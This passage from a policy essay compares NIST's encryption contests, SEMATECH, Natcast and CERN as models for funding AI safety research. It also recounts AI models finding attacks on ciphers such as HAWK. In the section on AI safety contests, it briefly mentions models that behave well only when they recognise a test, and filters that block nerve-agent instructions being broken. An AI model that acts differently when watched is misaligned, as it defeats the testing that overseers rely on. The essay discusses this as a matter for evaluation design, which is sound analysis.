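- RC6, from RSA Laboratories
- Twofish, from a team led by the American cryptographer Bruce Schneier
- Serpent, from three academics in Britain, Israel and Norway
- Rijndael, from two Belgians, Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen

In a questionnaire at an April 2000 conference, 86 people favoured Rijndael and 10 opposed it, while 13 favoured MARS and 84 opposed it. According to NIST, public comments closed on 15 May, the agency chose Rijndael on 2 October, and it released a draft standard in February 2001 for another 90 days of comment. NIST published the final standard on 26 November 2001.

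Rijndael arranges each block as a square of sixteen bytes. Each round replaces every byte using a table, shifts the rows, mixes the columns and combines the result with part of the key. There are ten rounds with a 128-bit key. The table comes from a published algebraic formula, so anyone can recompute it and check that nobody has hidden a trap door in it. The public had waited almost twenty years for IBM to explain the tables in DES.

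NIST still had to weigh security against speed. Its staff thought Serpent, Twofish and MARS had a high margin of safety and Rijndael only an adequate one, because researchers already had impractical attacks on up to seven of its ten rounds. But Rijndael was fast on nearly everything from smart cards to large computers. The margin has held up so far. Anthropic reports in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) that in July 2026 an AI model it developed made the best attack of its kind on seven rounds 200 to 800 times faster. That attack still requires the victim to encrypt 2^105 messages of the attacker's choosing, and it doesn't work on the full cipher.

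Only federal agencies had to use AES, but companies adopted it almost everywhere. The clearest sign of its influence on their products is that Intel built special instructions for AES into its processors from 2010, a step that would have made little sense without one dominant cipher. Without the contest, companies could still have protected their data by running DES three times over, which was safe but slow, or by using one of several free ciphers from the 1990s. They would probably have used a mix of decent ciphers, along with more bad ones.

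### Putting a price on AES

Under a contract with NIST, Leech, Ferris and Scott (2018) tried to measure the standard's benefits in *The Economic Impacts of the Advanced Encryption Standard, 1996-2017*. They surveyed government and business users of encryption and companies that make encryption hardware and software. Schneier (2019) quotes their main result in *Calculating the Benefits of the Advanced Encryption Standard*. The benefits for the 169 respondents came to about $8.9 billion, against $127 million in costs to NIST, a ratio of 70 to 1.

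NIST's headline figure, $250 billion over twenty years, came from extending the estimate to the whole economy. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reports that the ratio of benefits to costs ranged from 29 to 1 on the most conservative estimate to 1,976 to 1 for the whole economy. The top of that range is 68 times the bottom, so the exact total means very little.

The larger figure also depends on the assumption that 169 respondents represent an entire economy. And it is very hard to say what a company would have spent without AES. Schneier had a personal interest, since Twofish lost to Rijndael, but he did not attack the study. In an earlier post, *AES Resulted in a $250-Billion Economic Benefit* (2018), he wrote that he had "no idea how to even begin to assess" the study's quality.

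Still, the conclusion that AES was worth the money would hold even if the estimate were far too high. A twentieth of the estimated benefit to those 169 respondents would be $445 million, or three and a half times what NIST spent.

### What a quantum computer could break

Quantum computers are only a mild threat to AES. The best known quantum search would at most halve the effective length of a key, and a 256-bit key would still be secure. Public-key methods are much more vulnerable. In 1994 Peter Shor, a mathematician at Bell Laboratories, showed that a large quantum computer could factor the numbers that RSA relies on. Such a computer could also break the elliptic-curve methods that have since replaced RSA in many products.

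Shor's method turns factoring into a search for a repeating pattern. To factor 15, for example, the method divides successive powers of 7 by 15 and keeps the remainders. These are 7, 4, 13 and 1, repeating in a pattern of length 4. Raising 7 to half that length gives 49. Of the numbers on either side, 48 shares the factor 3 with 15, and 50 shares the factor 5. For a number of 600 digits, the pattern is far too long for an ordinary computer to find, but a quantum computer could work out its length efficiently.

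Nobody has yet built a quantum computer large enough to do this. But a spy agency can record encrypted traffic today and decrypt it once the agency has such a computer, so anything that has to stay secret for decades needs protection well before then.

### The post-quantum contest

In December 2016, NIST called for two kinds of replacement: methods for agreeing on a secret key and methods for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. The table compares the contest with what companies and open-source projects were doing at the same time.

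| Year | NIST's contest | Use in products |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Call for candidates (December) | Google's trial of New Hope in its Chrome browser (from July) |
| 2017 | 69 candidates accepted (December) | |
| 2019 | 26 candidates left (January) | Trial of two candidates, including SIKE, by Google and Cloudflare |
| 2020 | 15 candidates left (July) | |
| 2022 | Choice of Kyber and three signature methods (July) | NTRU Prime in OpenSSH (April); Kyber at Cloudflare (October) |
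| 2023 | Draft standards (August) | Kyber in Chrome (August) and the messaging app Signal (September) |
| 2024 | Three final standards (August) | Kyber in Apple's iMessage (March); the final version in Chrome (November) |
| 2025 | Choice of HQC as a backup for Kyber (March) | The final version as the default in OpenSSH (April) |

NIST (2024) published the first three standards on 13 August 2024, nearly eight years after the call. They cover Kyber, now officially ML-KEM, and two signature methods, Dilithium (ML-DSA) and SPHINCS+ (SLH-DSA). NIST was still working on a standard for the third signature method, Falcon, in mid-2026.

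Two post-quantum candidates were broken late in the competition. *Status Report on the Second Round* (Moody, Alagic and colleagues, 2020) had listed Rainbow as one of three signature finalists and SIKE as an alternate. In February 2022 Ward Beullens, then at IBM Research in Zurich, showed how to recover a Rainbow key at the lowest proposed security level in about 53 hours on a laptop. NIST kept SIKE for a fourth round on 5 July 2022, but before the end of the month Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru, two mathematicians in Belgium, had broken it in about an hour on a single processor core. Their attack used a theorem from 1997 to recover the key from extra information that SIKE's users had to publish about their secret calculations.

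Alarmingly, expert review took more than four years to find flaws this bad, but neither method had become a standard. Google and Cloudflare had tried SIKE on real traffic in 2019, combined with an ordinary elliptic-curve method so that an attacker would have had to break both. Most companies that deployed candidates early took the same precaution.

The contest was also less open at the end than at the beginning. Anyone could comment on the candidates, but NIST's staff made the choice, and they consulted the NSA. Daniel Bernstein, who had won the 1996 ruling that computer code is speech, sued NIST in 2022 for records of its dealings with the NSA. He had a stake in the outcome because he had helped design NTRU Prime, which lost to Kyber, but his request was fair after Dual_EC_DRBG.

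### Who led whom

Companies put post-quantum encryption into products before NIST standardized it. Google began its first trial before NIST issued its call for proposals, and Kyber was protecting a good deal of web traffic before the standard was final. Companies also employed much of the talent. Kyber's designers included employees of IBM, Arm and the chipmaker NXP. One interpretation is that NIST wrote down what industry was already doing.

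In choosing a method, however, developers seem to have followed NIST. When Google started its trial in 2016, it said it did not want New Hope to become a standard by default and planned to stop within two years. Cloudflare turned on post-quantum encryption for all the websites it serves in 2022, according to Cloudflare (2026), but only in October, three months after NIST picked Kyber. heise's *Cloudflare aims for full quantum security by 2029* confirms that the company draws its methods from NIST's process. OpenSSH, the free program that administrators use to log in to distant computers, had gone ahead with NTRU Prime in April 2022, but three years later its developers changed the default to ML-KEM.

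Apple and Signal are the most telling cases because each writes the software at both ends of every conversation and could have used any method without cutting off any users. Both chose Kyber, evidently because they valued the years of public attacks it had survived. Google then replaced Kyber in Chrome with the final ML-KEM, although the two were incompatible and Kyber was working.

So the contest shaped which method companies used, but had less influence on timing, which they largely decided themselves. Without NIST, Google might well have settled on something like New Hope, which shares some designers and much of its mathematics with Kyber. The result might have been similar, but fewer rivals would have tried to break it before it was used. NIST also negotiated licences with holders of patents that might have covered Kyber. A single company would have had less reason to secure those licences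 for everyone.

### Buyers and browsers

NIST cannot order a private company to use a standard, but federal agencies must use its standards for unclassified data, and they buy products that accredited laboratories have tested. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Cooper, 2026) sets out how agencies will move to the new methods under an executive order and a White House budget office memorandum. *NIST IR 8547 Final* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that NIST IR 8547 deprecates RSA and elliptic-curve methods at every approved key size after 2030. The agencies' deadline is 2031, according to *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines* (Coker, 2026). A company that sells a product to both government and private customers has little reason to keep an older version for the private ones.

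Interoperability also gives companies a reason to adopt a published standard without a government order. A browser and a website can only use a new method if both support it. If 80% of browsers and 80% of websites adopted post-quantum encryption independently, only 64% of connections would use it. If half of those websites chose a different method from the browsers, the share would fall to 32%. A published standard helps companies avoid that mismatch.

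Adoption has been quick by the standards of the Internet. In April 2026 over 65% of human traffic to Cloudflare used post-quantum encryption, and by December 73% of human connections did, according to GeekRadar's *Cloudflare is speeding up its post-quantum upgrade. Website identity is next* (2026). Since Cloudflare enabled this encryption on its servers years ago, these numbers mainly measure how many visitors have an up-to-date browser. The share for the Internet as a whole is probably lower.

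The 73% also covers only the agreement on a secret key, and those connections still rely on older signatures to prove that a website is genuine. Companies had good reason to replace key agreement first, because a future quantum computer could decrypt a conversation recorded today but could not retroactively impersonate a website. On 3 December 2026 Cloudflare moved its deadline for replacing everything from 2029 to 2027, saying that research accelerated by AI had made the change more urgent.

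### HAWK

In 2022, NIST opened another contest, this time for additional signature methods. Kyber, Dilithium and Falcon all depend on lattices, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions, and NIST did not want to rely so heavily on one kind of mathematics. NIST's slides *Update on the NIST standardization of additional signature schemes* (2025) state that any new lattice method would have to perform significantly better than those already chosen or offer substantial additional security. NIST accepted 40 of the 50 submissions. It kept 14 in October 2024 and nine on 14 May 2026, according to its *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round* (2026). HAWK was the only lattice method among the nine. It was fast, produced signatures of just 555 bytes, and needed only whole-number arithmetic.

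HAWK's security depends roughly on how hard it is to recognise a simple grid after a rotation. Earlier research had shown that an attacker could exploit a certain hidden symmetry of the grid, but nobody knew whether an attacker could find it. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, found that the symmetry appears as the shortest line between two points in another grid that anyone can construct. Finding that line is still very slow, but the search involves far fewer dimensions than the attacks HAWK's designers had planned for.

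Anthropic reports that the work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. The one researcher involved had a background in theoretical computer science but was not a lattice expert, and mostly advised on project management. Several copies of the model worked in parallel. One dismissed the key idea as infeasible, another found a way to use it, and the two exchanged messages until they agreed that it worked.

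The attack effectively halves HAWK's key strength. For HAWK-256, a small version the designers provided as a target, the expected number of steps needed to recover a key fell from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. The attack is still impractical against the versions meant for real use. Doubling the size of the keys would restore their strength but also remove most of the reason for choosing HAWK over Falcon.

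Anthropic sent the attack to HAWK's designers in June 2026. It published the attack on 28 July, and the designers withdrew HAWK the next day, after confirming the result, according to The Hacker News (2026).

In one sense the contest did what NIST wanted. In December 2025 a NIST mathematician had asked for more attacks on the candidates (Liu (2025), in *reminder about "Additional Digital Signatures for Post-Quantum Cryptography," round 2*). In their May 2026 status report, Alagic, Bros and colleagues (2026) had encouraged further study of the assumption that failed. An outsider could respond because the full design was public. Eight other candidates remained, and nobody had to replace any product.

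Human reviewers missed the attack on HAWK during two rounds and two years of expert review, even though it needed no new mathematics. The cryptographer Matthew Green describes the attack on his blog, Cryptography Engineering (2026), as a much more thorough use of tools that everyone in the field already had. Public review depends on competent people finding time to examine each candidate, and for most candidates few do.

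AI also helped refute a mistaken claim of an attack. On 25 June four researchers had published what appeared to be a much worse attack on HAWK, one that would have made it practically useless at any key size. Saarinen spent two days programming the attack with the help of AI models, as he describes in *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (2026). It succeeded in 17 of 2,467 trials on a toy version and in none of 51 on a version twice as large, and he traced the problem to one faulty assumption. His refutation appeared on 5 July. One of the four researchers, Cong Ling, wrote afterwards that his group had been "outpaced by AI in both cases".

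Saarinen also worries about who gets to use such models. He compares the restrictions American companies place on them to the government's attempts to control cryptography in the 1990s. Mythos Preview was not publicly available at the time, and Anthropic showed its results to the US government and industry partners before publishing them. Open review works best when outsiders can attack a design as well as anyone else, and they are less able to do so if a few companies have far better tools.

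In November Anthropic's models produced a quantum attack on some of the lattice problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) explains that, at the key sizes people use, the attack needs vastly more computation than older ones. But it also means that larger keys would add much less protection against quantum computers than cryptographers had believed, and the group expects the attack to improve. The group advises everyone to continue the transition and asks NIST to standardise more varied methods, even if some are less efficient. NIST had already begun to diversify with HQC, which does not use lattices, and with the new signature contest, but only after choosing lattices for three of its first four methods.

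### A small staff and a lot of volunteers

Sixteen people at NIST wrote the May 2026 report, which gives a rough idea of the team's size. NIST spent $127 million on AES between 1996 and 2017, an average of about $6 million a year. The industry that depends on this work is much larger. Gartner, a research firm, put worldwide spending on information security at $213 billion for 2025. The White House estimated in 2024 that moving federal civilian systems to post-quantum methods would cost about $7.1 billion by 2035.

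NIST could manage with so few people because others did most of the work. Its *Post-Quantum Cryptography* page for the new signature contest lists nine teams with more than 100 designers. Universities, companies and other research funders paid the salaries of these designers and of most of the people who tried to break the candidate algorithms. A contest therefore costs society much more than it costs the agency that runs it. But the contests did not crowd out private research. Companies joined because winning brought prestige and some influence over a standard they would have to use anyway.

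### Is this easier than safety research?

The US government's AI testing center, founded as the US AI Safety Institute, is part of NIST, so NIST's contests are a natural model to consider for AI safety. An obvious objection is that NIST could specify success for AES in advance by stating the block size, the key lengths and how it would measure speed. Nobody can write a comparable specification for an AI system that reliably acts as its users intend.

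This is largely right, but it overstates how much NIST could specify. The most important requirement was security, and no test can show that a cipher is secure. SIKE met every written requirement until the week researchers broke it. Cryptographers can, however, agree in advance that a cipher has failed if an attack takes less computation than its designers claimed. Often anybody can check an attack by running it, though even in cryptography that isn't always possible. The attack on HAWK-256 runs in a few hours, but the faster attack on seven rounds of AES took two Anthropic researchers nearly a month to check, after the model had found it in a week.

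Some AI safety failures are as easy to recognise as a broken cipher. If a company builds a filter to stop its model from explaining how to make a nerve agent, anyone who gets the explanation out has broken the filter, so a contest could work quite well there. A contest would work badly for finding out whether a model behaves well only when it recognises a test. No number of passed tests would rule that out, because such a model, unlike a cipher, acts differently when it is being tested.

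The entrants in NIST's contests published complete designs and left them unchanged for months while others attacked them, but AI companies keep their best models secret and replace them several times a year. AI companies also have less need for a common standard. A browser maker that ignores ML-KEM gives up post-quantum protection with most websites, whereas an AI company's products will still work if it ignores the winner of a safety contest, so it can do so unless a large customer or a regulator requires it to adopt the winner.

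## SEMATECH: a public subsidy for an industry's own research

SEMATECH was meant to strengthen American chipmakers against Japanese rivals, not to restrain them, but it is the main American model for research that a government and competing firms fund together. The firms paid about half the cost and chose the topics, whereas NIST ran its cipher contests itself and chose the winners. SEMATECH is therefore unusually good evidence of what happens when companies set a public program's agenda.

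### Behind in the factory

Chipmakers build circuits on thin discs of silicon called wafers, then cut the wafers into chips. Some chips are always faulty, and the share that works is called the yield. According to GAO's *Lessons Learned From SEMATECH* (1992), Japan replaced the United States as the leading producer of semiconductors in 1985, and its factories had higher yields and therefore lower costs.

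While Congress was considering whether to pay for SEMATECH, the Congressional Budget Office published *The Benefits and Risks of Federal Funding for Sematech* (Webre, 1987), which located the American weakness in manufacturing rather than design. US chipmakers spent about $2 billion a year on research, but only $200 million to $300 million of it on how to make chips. Webre attributed the low spending on manufacturing research partly to spillovers. A firm could protect a new chip design to some extent, but rivals could copy a better production method fairly easily, often by buying the same machines. The companies that built the machines had more reason to improve them, but many were too small to afford much research.

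The Defense Department worried about depending on foreign chips because American strategy relied on having fewer but more advanced weapons than the Soviet Union. A Pentagon advisory board warned about this dependence in February 1987. The Japanese government had helped pay for a joint research project among Japanese chipmakers in the late 1970s, and Americans credited that project with much of Japan's progress.

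American firms incorporated SEMATECH in August 1987, and fourteen had joined by 1988, including IBM, Intel, Motorola, AT&T and Texas Instruments. In December 1987 Congress authorised the Defense Department to contribute up to $100 million a year in matching funds, about half of SEMATECH's $200 million annual budget. The department's research agency, DARPA, oversaw the grant. SEMATECH built a small factory in Austin, Texas, to test equipment and methods. It could not sell chips, and its members remained free to do any research of their own. More than half of its 400 technical staff were on loan from member firms.

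Only American-owned chipmakers could join SEMATECH. The consortium turned away a Japanese-owned applicant in 1988, though historians disagree on whether the applicant was Hitachi or NEC.

### The price of membership

Each member paid 1% of its semiconductor revenue, with a minimum of $1 million a year and a maximum of $15 million.

| Yearly chip revenue | 1% of revenue | Dues | Dues as a share of revenue |
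|---|---|---|---|
| $40 million | $400,000 | $1 million | 2.5% |
| $500 million | $5 million | $5 million | 1% |
| $2 billion | $20 million | $15 million | 0.75% |

A firm with $500 million in revenue therefore got access to a $200 million program for $5 million. The planners had wanted a cap so that no single company could dominate, but the cap also meant that the largest firms paid the lowest rate. The smallest firms paid the highest rate because of the minimum.

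GAO interviewed executives at ten chipmakers that had not joined. Most said they were too small to pay the minimum dues, and they generally reported little or no benefit from SEMATECH's research. Five of the ten still thought the consortium was improving the industry's competitive position at least moderately. Lower dues might have brought some of them in, but an industry analyst told GAO that the consortium had to offer members something others could not get for free, or firms would have no reason to pay.

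### From production methods to machines

SEMATECH first planned to spend more than 80% of its budget in-house, mostly on developing and demonstrating advanced production methods in its own factory. DARPA doubted that the plan was adequate. Before releasing money in May 1988, it got SEMATECH to promise a detailed operating plan and to set aside at least 20% for research outside the consortium.

In 1989 an internal SEMATECH study found that members intended to buy less than 40% of the equipment for their advanced factories from American suppliers. Orders that low threatened to put the suppliers out of business and leave American chipmakers dependent on Japanese machines. SEMATECH moved money from production methods to equipment and dropped its work on testing and packaging finished chips. By 1991 it was spending about 48% of its budget on outside research, mainly through contracts with suppliers,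 and using only about 60% of its factory's capacity.

Competitors could also collaborate more easily on equipment. The members bought many of the same kinds of machine, so a more reliable one helped them all, and no firm had to reveal a production method that gave it an advantage. Some of the firms' secrecy had been pointless. Several told GAO that, once they started talking, they found they had been guarding similar secrets and struggling with similar problems.

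The members also agreed in 1990 to treat suppliers less like adversaries, for example by telling them how their machines performed in daily use. Of 26 suppliers GAO interviewed, 23 said relations had improved. Member executives reported that SEMATECH had led them to buy more American equipment. This is good evidence that the consortium changed firms' decisions, though it comes from people with an interest in saying so. The government's influence on the change is harder to see. DARPA had pushed for outside research, but the members went much further than it had asked, for their own reasons.

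LSI Logic and Micron Technology announced in January 1992 that they were leaving SEMATECH, and Harris followed a year later. All three disliked the new direction, complaining that SEMATECH had stopped developing processes for more advanced chips and was giving money to equipment companies instead. They may have been right that this didn't serve their interests, because fourteen firms with different products could not all want the same research. Larger members were also reputed to have more influence over the budget.

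### GAO's eight lessons

GAO reviewed the first five years in 1992 and drew eight lessons for future consortia:

1. Firms should lead the consortium and pay at least half of its costs.
2. Before it gets public money, it should assess the whole industry, including suppliers, and write a plan with realistic goals.
3. Senior executives from member firms should help set priorities and check progress.
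4. It should improve relations between manufacturers and their main suppliers, unless the industry's structure makes this inappropriate.
5. It should favour projects that are useful throughout the industry.
6. Because the public is paying, it should consider giving smaller firms some access.
7. Nobody should assume that better technology will create more American jobs.
8. Officials should set criteria for ending public funding.

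The second and eighth lessons were criticisms. SEMATECH had promised to restore American leadership in manufacturing by the end of 1992. GAO expected it to bring American equipment level with Japanese equipment by then, but expected Japanese yields to remain higher. SEMATECH might also have avoided building such an expensive factory if it had examined the suppliers' troubles earlier. Its officials replied that a consortium has to be able to change its plans. That is true, but the problem that led them to change theirs already existed in 1987.

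Congress had set no criteria for stopping the grant. GAO suggested several, such as reducing the government's share each year or stopping once American firms had caught up. SEMATECH officials proposed continuing the grant until one of the largest members decided to leave, which would have left the decision to the firms that benefited most from the subsidy.

### Who chooses the research

GAO's first lesson makes sense for its purpose. Chipmakers knew where their factories were weak, and paying half the cost gave them a reason not to waste the money. Congress had deliberately limited the Defense Department's power to change the research program.

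The Pentagon had already tried choosing the research itself. Its Very High Speed Integrated Circuits (VHSIC) program began in 1980 and cost roughly $1 billion over the following decade. According to Webre, it aimed to push an emerging technology toward expected military needs, and commercial success and foreign competition were side issues. He thought the department was used to buying performance at almost any price. Its missile-defence program, for instance, planned to pay $1,200 each for a type of fast memory chip in 1988, when a fast commercial version cost $20 or less. Prototypes are always expensive, but a chipmaker selling to computer companies could do little with research of that kind. The military also bought too small a fraction of American chips to steer the rest of the industry through its purchases.

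SEMATECH's members were much more likely to use its results because they had asked for the research, but this also meant that the program mostly followed what firms wanted. GAO recommended industry leadership for consortia meant to improve their members' competitive position. But if a consortium were meant to find dangerous faults in its members' products, those members could lose sales whenever the research succeeded. Company contributions to AI safety funds raise the same problem.

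### The risks Webre foresaw

Webre warned in 1987 that SEMATECH's results might spread abroad too quickly. At first, equipment makers that developed machines with SEMATECH's help could not sell them to non-members for a year. The suppliers objected because they needed export sales to survive, and Japan bought 42% of the world's chipmaking equipment in 1991. SEMATECH dropped the ban that year and kept only its members' right to get new machines first. Japanese chipmakers could then buy equipment that American taxpayers had helped fund. By 1992 several members had also formed partnerships with foreign competitors, such as IBM with Toshiba and Texas Instruments with Hitachi.

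He also worried that members might collude, for example by setting standards that shut other firms out. SEMATECH did develop common standards, including methods for evaluating equipment, but GAO counted them as a benefit because suppliers no longer had to adapt their products as much for each customer.

Another risk was that a single research agenda might be wrong for every member at once. Webre compared this to the complaint that federal programs had steered commercial nuclear power toward water-cooled reactors largely because submarines already used them. By its own later judgment, SEMATECH started with the wrong priorities, but it corrected them within about two years. It helped that members still ran their own laboratories and did not rely on SEMATECH for everything.

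Webre also doubted that rivals would keep cooperating once business improved. An earlier joint effort, Operation Leapfrog, had collapsed during the boom of 1983 and 1984. SEMATECH lasted much longer, perhaps because it had a building, a staff and a subsidy. His last concern was that other struggling industries would ask for the same treatment. In 1991 the Energy Department joined a battery consortium with a four-year budget of $260 million, but this was only one more consortium.

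### Did members spend less on research?

In the best-known evaluation, *High-tech R&D subsidies*, University of Chicago economists Irwin and Klenow (1996) tested two explanations of what SEMATECH did for its members.

They called the first the "commitment" hypothesis. Each firm does too little of the research that rivals can copy, so the members promise one another to do more of it. Their total research spending should then rise, by at most the $100 million that members paid in dues. Public money makes sense in this case because firms would otherwise be tempted to let others pay.

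Under the "sharing" hypothesis, the members had been doing the same research separately and could now do it once, so their spending should fall. If every dollar SEMATECH spends replaces ten cents of research at each of its fourteen members, a SEMATECH budget of $200 million lets each member cut its own research by $20 million and know as much as before. Together they save $280 million and pay $100 million in dues, so private spending falls by $180 million.

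Irwin and Klenow collected financial data on 71 firms from 1970 to 1993, including six of the fourteen members. They compared research spending as a share of sales at members and non-members, adjusting for each firm's usual level, its age and industry-wide swings. Membership appeared to lower the share by 1.0 to 1.8 percentage points. Taking 1.4 points as typical, they estimated that members would have spent about $300 million more in 1991 without SEMATECH. They concluded that sharing fitted the evidence better than commitment.

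The $300 million reduction is relative to what the economists thought members would otherwise have spent. Members' average research spending rose after 1988, from 10.5% of sales to 11.4%, but it rose far more at other firms, from 7.4% to 11.3%. When Irwin and Klenow asked all fourteen members, only five answered. Three said SEMATECH had not changed their total research spending, and two said it had let them spend less.

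The estimate has not held up well. In *SEMATECH Revisited* (2003), Flamm and Wang obtained some of the original data and could not reproduce many of the published results. The tables for research as a share of sales and as a share of assets had been swapped, and a reported fall of 1.04 percentage points should have been about 0.01. When they used the same data and years but gave larger firms more weight, the fall was 1.53 points. The result therefore depended heavily on whether very small firms counted as much as large ones such as Intel.

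The comparison group was also odd. By Flamm and Wang's count, only 11 of the 71 firms were broad chipmakers like the members, and 12 did not make or design chips at all. They added 46 firms and extended the data to 1998, but this made the estimates less precise. For the broad chipmakers alone, one method gave a long-run increase in research spending of 2.3% of sales, and another gave a decrease of 8.7%. Such a large decrease is hard to believe for firms that spent around 11% of sales on research in total. Flamm and Wang thought the data suggested that members had spent somewhat less on research because of SEMATECH, but they had little confidence in their own estimates or anyone else's.

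### Why less spending need not mean waste

Even a reliable finding that members spent less would not show that SEMATECH was a waste. In the example above, $200 million of shared work replaces $280 million of repetitive work, and every firm knows as much as before. Private spending still falls by $180 million, which looks like a bad case of crowding out if spending is all that is measured.

A better objection is that the firms did not need the subsidy. In the same example, they could have paid the whole $200 million themselves and still come out $80 million ahead. Irwin and Klenow similarly argued that sharing does not justify public funding, because firms already have a strong incentive to share.

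Flamm and Wang replied that shared research can also lead firms to start projects they would otherwise have rejected. Suppose two companies each need the same $30 million of preliminary work, plus $20 million of their own development, to create a product worth $40 million. Neither will spend $50 million to earn $40 million. If they share the preliminary work, each pays $35 million and both go ahead. Research spending rises from nothing to $70 million, even though neither company can copy the other's product. Whether a subsidy is justified still depends on what the public gains beyond the firms' own profits, and nobody has measured this for SEMATECH.

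Operation Leapfrog is some evidence that firms would not have cooperated without the subsidy. However, chipmakers already belonged to smaller research cooperatives that worked reasonably well. The subsidy probably made a large consortium possible sooner, but it is hard to say whether the firms would eventually have built one without it.

Flamm and Wang describe two other evaluations of what members got for their money. Link, Teece and Finan calculated the return that member firms earned on a sample of projects completed by April 1993. The firms had never kept consistent records of the benefits, so some of their answers were little better than guesses. The researchers counted a benefit as zero when a firm would not put a number on it, which probably made the calculated return too low. They did not try to estimate the return to the public, which matters most for judging a subsidy.

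John Horrigan found that after SEMATECH announced technical results, the shares of members that both made and used chips, such as IBM and Hewlett-Packard, rose strongly, while those of specialised chipmakers such as Intel hardly moved. Some non-members seemed to gain as well, which suggests that the research had spillovers. Intel, however, believed it had saved $200 million to $300 million through better production, in return for paying about $17 million a year.

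### Did SEMATECH rescue the industry?

American chipmakers recovered much of their lost ground in the early 1990s, and many people in the industry gave SEMATECH part of the credit. But the recovery began too early for SEMATECH to be a likely cause of its first part. Webre reported in September 1987, a month after SEMATECH's incorporation, that the industry was already returning to profit. In Irwin and Klenow's data, profits recovered clearly from 1988. SEMATECH received its first federal money in May 1988 and expected to take until the end of 1992 to show that it could make advanced chips entirely on American equipment.

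Trade policy also helped American chipmakers in this period. In the summer of 1986, Japan and the United States signed an agreement under which Japanese firms would sell memory chips at or above their average cost and Japanese customers would buy more American chips. Memory prices in the United States quadrupled overnight. The US government later accused Japanese firms of selling too cheaply in other countries and put tariffs on $300 million of Japanese imports. Japan's trade ministry also pressed Japanese chipmakers to produce less. Partly as a result, American chip shipments rose substantially, but American computer makers had to pay more for memory.

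The dollar also lost much of its value against foreign currencies, which made American chips cheaper abroad. The market shifted from memory chips, where Japanese firms were strongest, toward microprocessors, where Intel and other American firms led. Irwin and Klenow thought these causes might explain most of the recovery.

The case that SEMATECH helped the equipment makers is stronger. It gave them contracts, tested their machines and persuaded their customers to treat them better, and its member companies said they had bought more from these suppliers. Flamm and Wang found no clear effect on the suppliers' research spending, but a large order could have kept a supplier in business without raising the share of sales it spent on research. SEMATECH probably made the later recovery somewhat stronger, especially among suppliers, but there is no good evidence that it saved the industry.

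### After the subsidy

In 1994 SEMATECH announced that it would give up its federal grant, and the subsidy ended by mutual agreement in fiscal year 1996. The members kept the consortium going and paid more than they had before. Flamm and Wang conclude that a good part of the membership must have thought SEMATECH was worth the money, which they regard as the one certain thing about it. The members' payments are better evidence than a survey, because the firms were spending their own money with no government match. But the payments show only that the members benefited, and they suggest that by 1996, at least, the members could have funded the whole consortium themselves.

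Without the grant, SEMATECH had less reason to stay American. In 1995 it began a project with foreign companies on equipment for larger wafers, and by 1999 it had reorganised as International SEMATECH. A few years later it had eight American and five foreign members. The consortium had outlived its original purpose of keeping a technology under national control.

SEMATECH declined later, when the industry had fewer and larger firms that could pay for more research themselves or work directly with the few companies that made the most advanced machines. It moved its headquarters from Austin to Albany, New York, and lost several important members, including Intel. In 2015 it became part of a state polytechnic institute in Albany.

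### Natcast

Congress tried a similar idea on a much larger scale in the CHIPS Act of 2022, which provided $39 billion for chip factories and suppliers and $11 billion for research. Part of the research money was for a National Semiconductor Technology Center, which under the law was to be a consortium of government and private firms. Commerce Department officials arranged for a new nonprofit, Natcast, to run the center and awarded Natcast up to $7.4 billion. They signed the last and largest agreement in January 2025, in the final week of the Biden administration.

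Natcast's planners wanted it to last for decades. *Trump Administration Overhauls CHIPS R&D Plans* (Zhang, 2025) reports that they made it independent partly to protect long-term research from yearly budget fights. Some of them took as their model imec, a Belgian research centre that began in 1984 with only government money and by 2024 got 75% of its budget from industry. Natcast signed up 200 companies and academic institutions and planned three shared facilities, including one in Albany where members could use machines that print the finest circuits.

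On 25 August 2025 the new commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, cancelled the award. In a letter to Natcast's chief executive, Lutnick (2025) said the department had set the company up in violation of a federal law that stops agencies from creating corporations to do government work unless Congress specifically allows it. Justice Department lawyers had earlier advised informally that the plan was legal, but now decided that their reasoning had been mistaken. Lutnick also objected that the agreement constrained later administrations, and called Natcast a "slush fund" for supporters of the previous one. Natcast laid off its staff and stopped operating in September.

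The legal argument would have been harder to make against SEMATECH, because its member firms had incorporated it themselves before Congress authorised any grants. They also paid half of its costs from the start, so it could survive when the public money ended. Natcast was supposed to become self-supporting eventually, but it had barely begun when it lost nearly all its funding after a change of government, even though the money had been put in a separate company.

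The department has since taken what its staff called a more "venture capital-style approach". It invites individual companies to apply for funding and may ask for shares or royalties in return. By July 2026 it had awarded $900 million of the research money to three companies, all of which agreed to give it equity. Taxpayers could profit, but a company has less reason to share its results with competitors than a consortium does.

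In April 2026 the department released a new charter under which it would run the National Semiconductor Technology Center itself. GAO's *Commerce Needs Plan to Meet CHIPS for America R&D Requirements* (2026) found that the charter lacked a detailed plan for meeting the law's requirements, and the department agreed to write one. GAO reported that the change led to $64.1 million in closing expenses and the loss of at least two years of planning. A former Commerce official told Zhang that companies had spent years helping to set up Natcast, and that many would probably not take part in whatever replaced it.

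## CERN and the World Wide Web

Natcast lost nearly all its money within months of a change of government, whereas CERN has kept its public funding since 1954. CERN's durability is one reason people propose a "CERN for AI". But CERN exists to study particles, and no company has raced it to do that. Firms did race to develop the World Wide Web, which began as a side project at CERN, but CERN's managers gave the Web away and stopped funding it soon afterwards.

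### A treaty laboratory

The twelve European countries that founded CERN agreed in its *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) to pay for research "of a pure scientific and fundamental character". The laboratory may not do military work, and it must publish its results or otherwise make them generally available. Its staff may not take instructions from any government.

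Each CERN member contributes in proportion to its average national income over the latest three years with available figures, and the Council revises the scale every three years. Every member has one vote on the Council, regardless of what it pays. Suppose a laboratory on this model has three members, with national incomes of €600 billion, €200 billion and €100 billion, and an annual budget of €90 million. They would pay €60 million, €20 million and €10 million. The two smaller members could adopt the budget by the required two-thirds majority while paying only a third of it. The Council can protect large members by capping any one member's share. A country that owes more than two years' contributions loses its vote.

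Under CERN's treaty, a government that wants to leave has to give notice and keep paying until the end of the following financial year, so a new minister cannot end its contributions immediately. But the treaty doesn't guarantee a generous budget, and in the 1990s the member governments pressed CERN to cut its staff.

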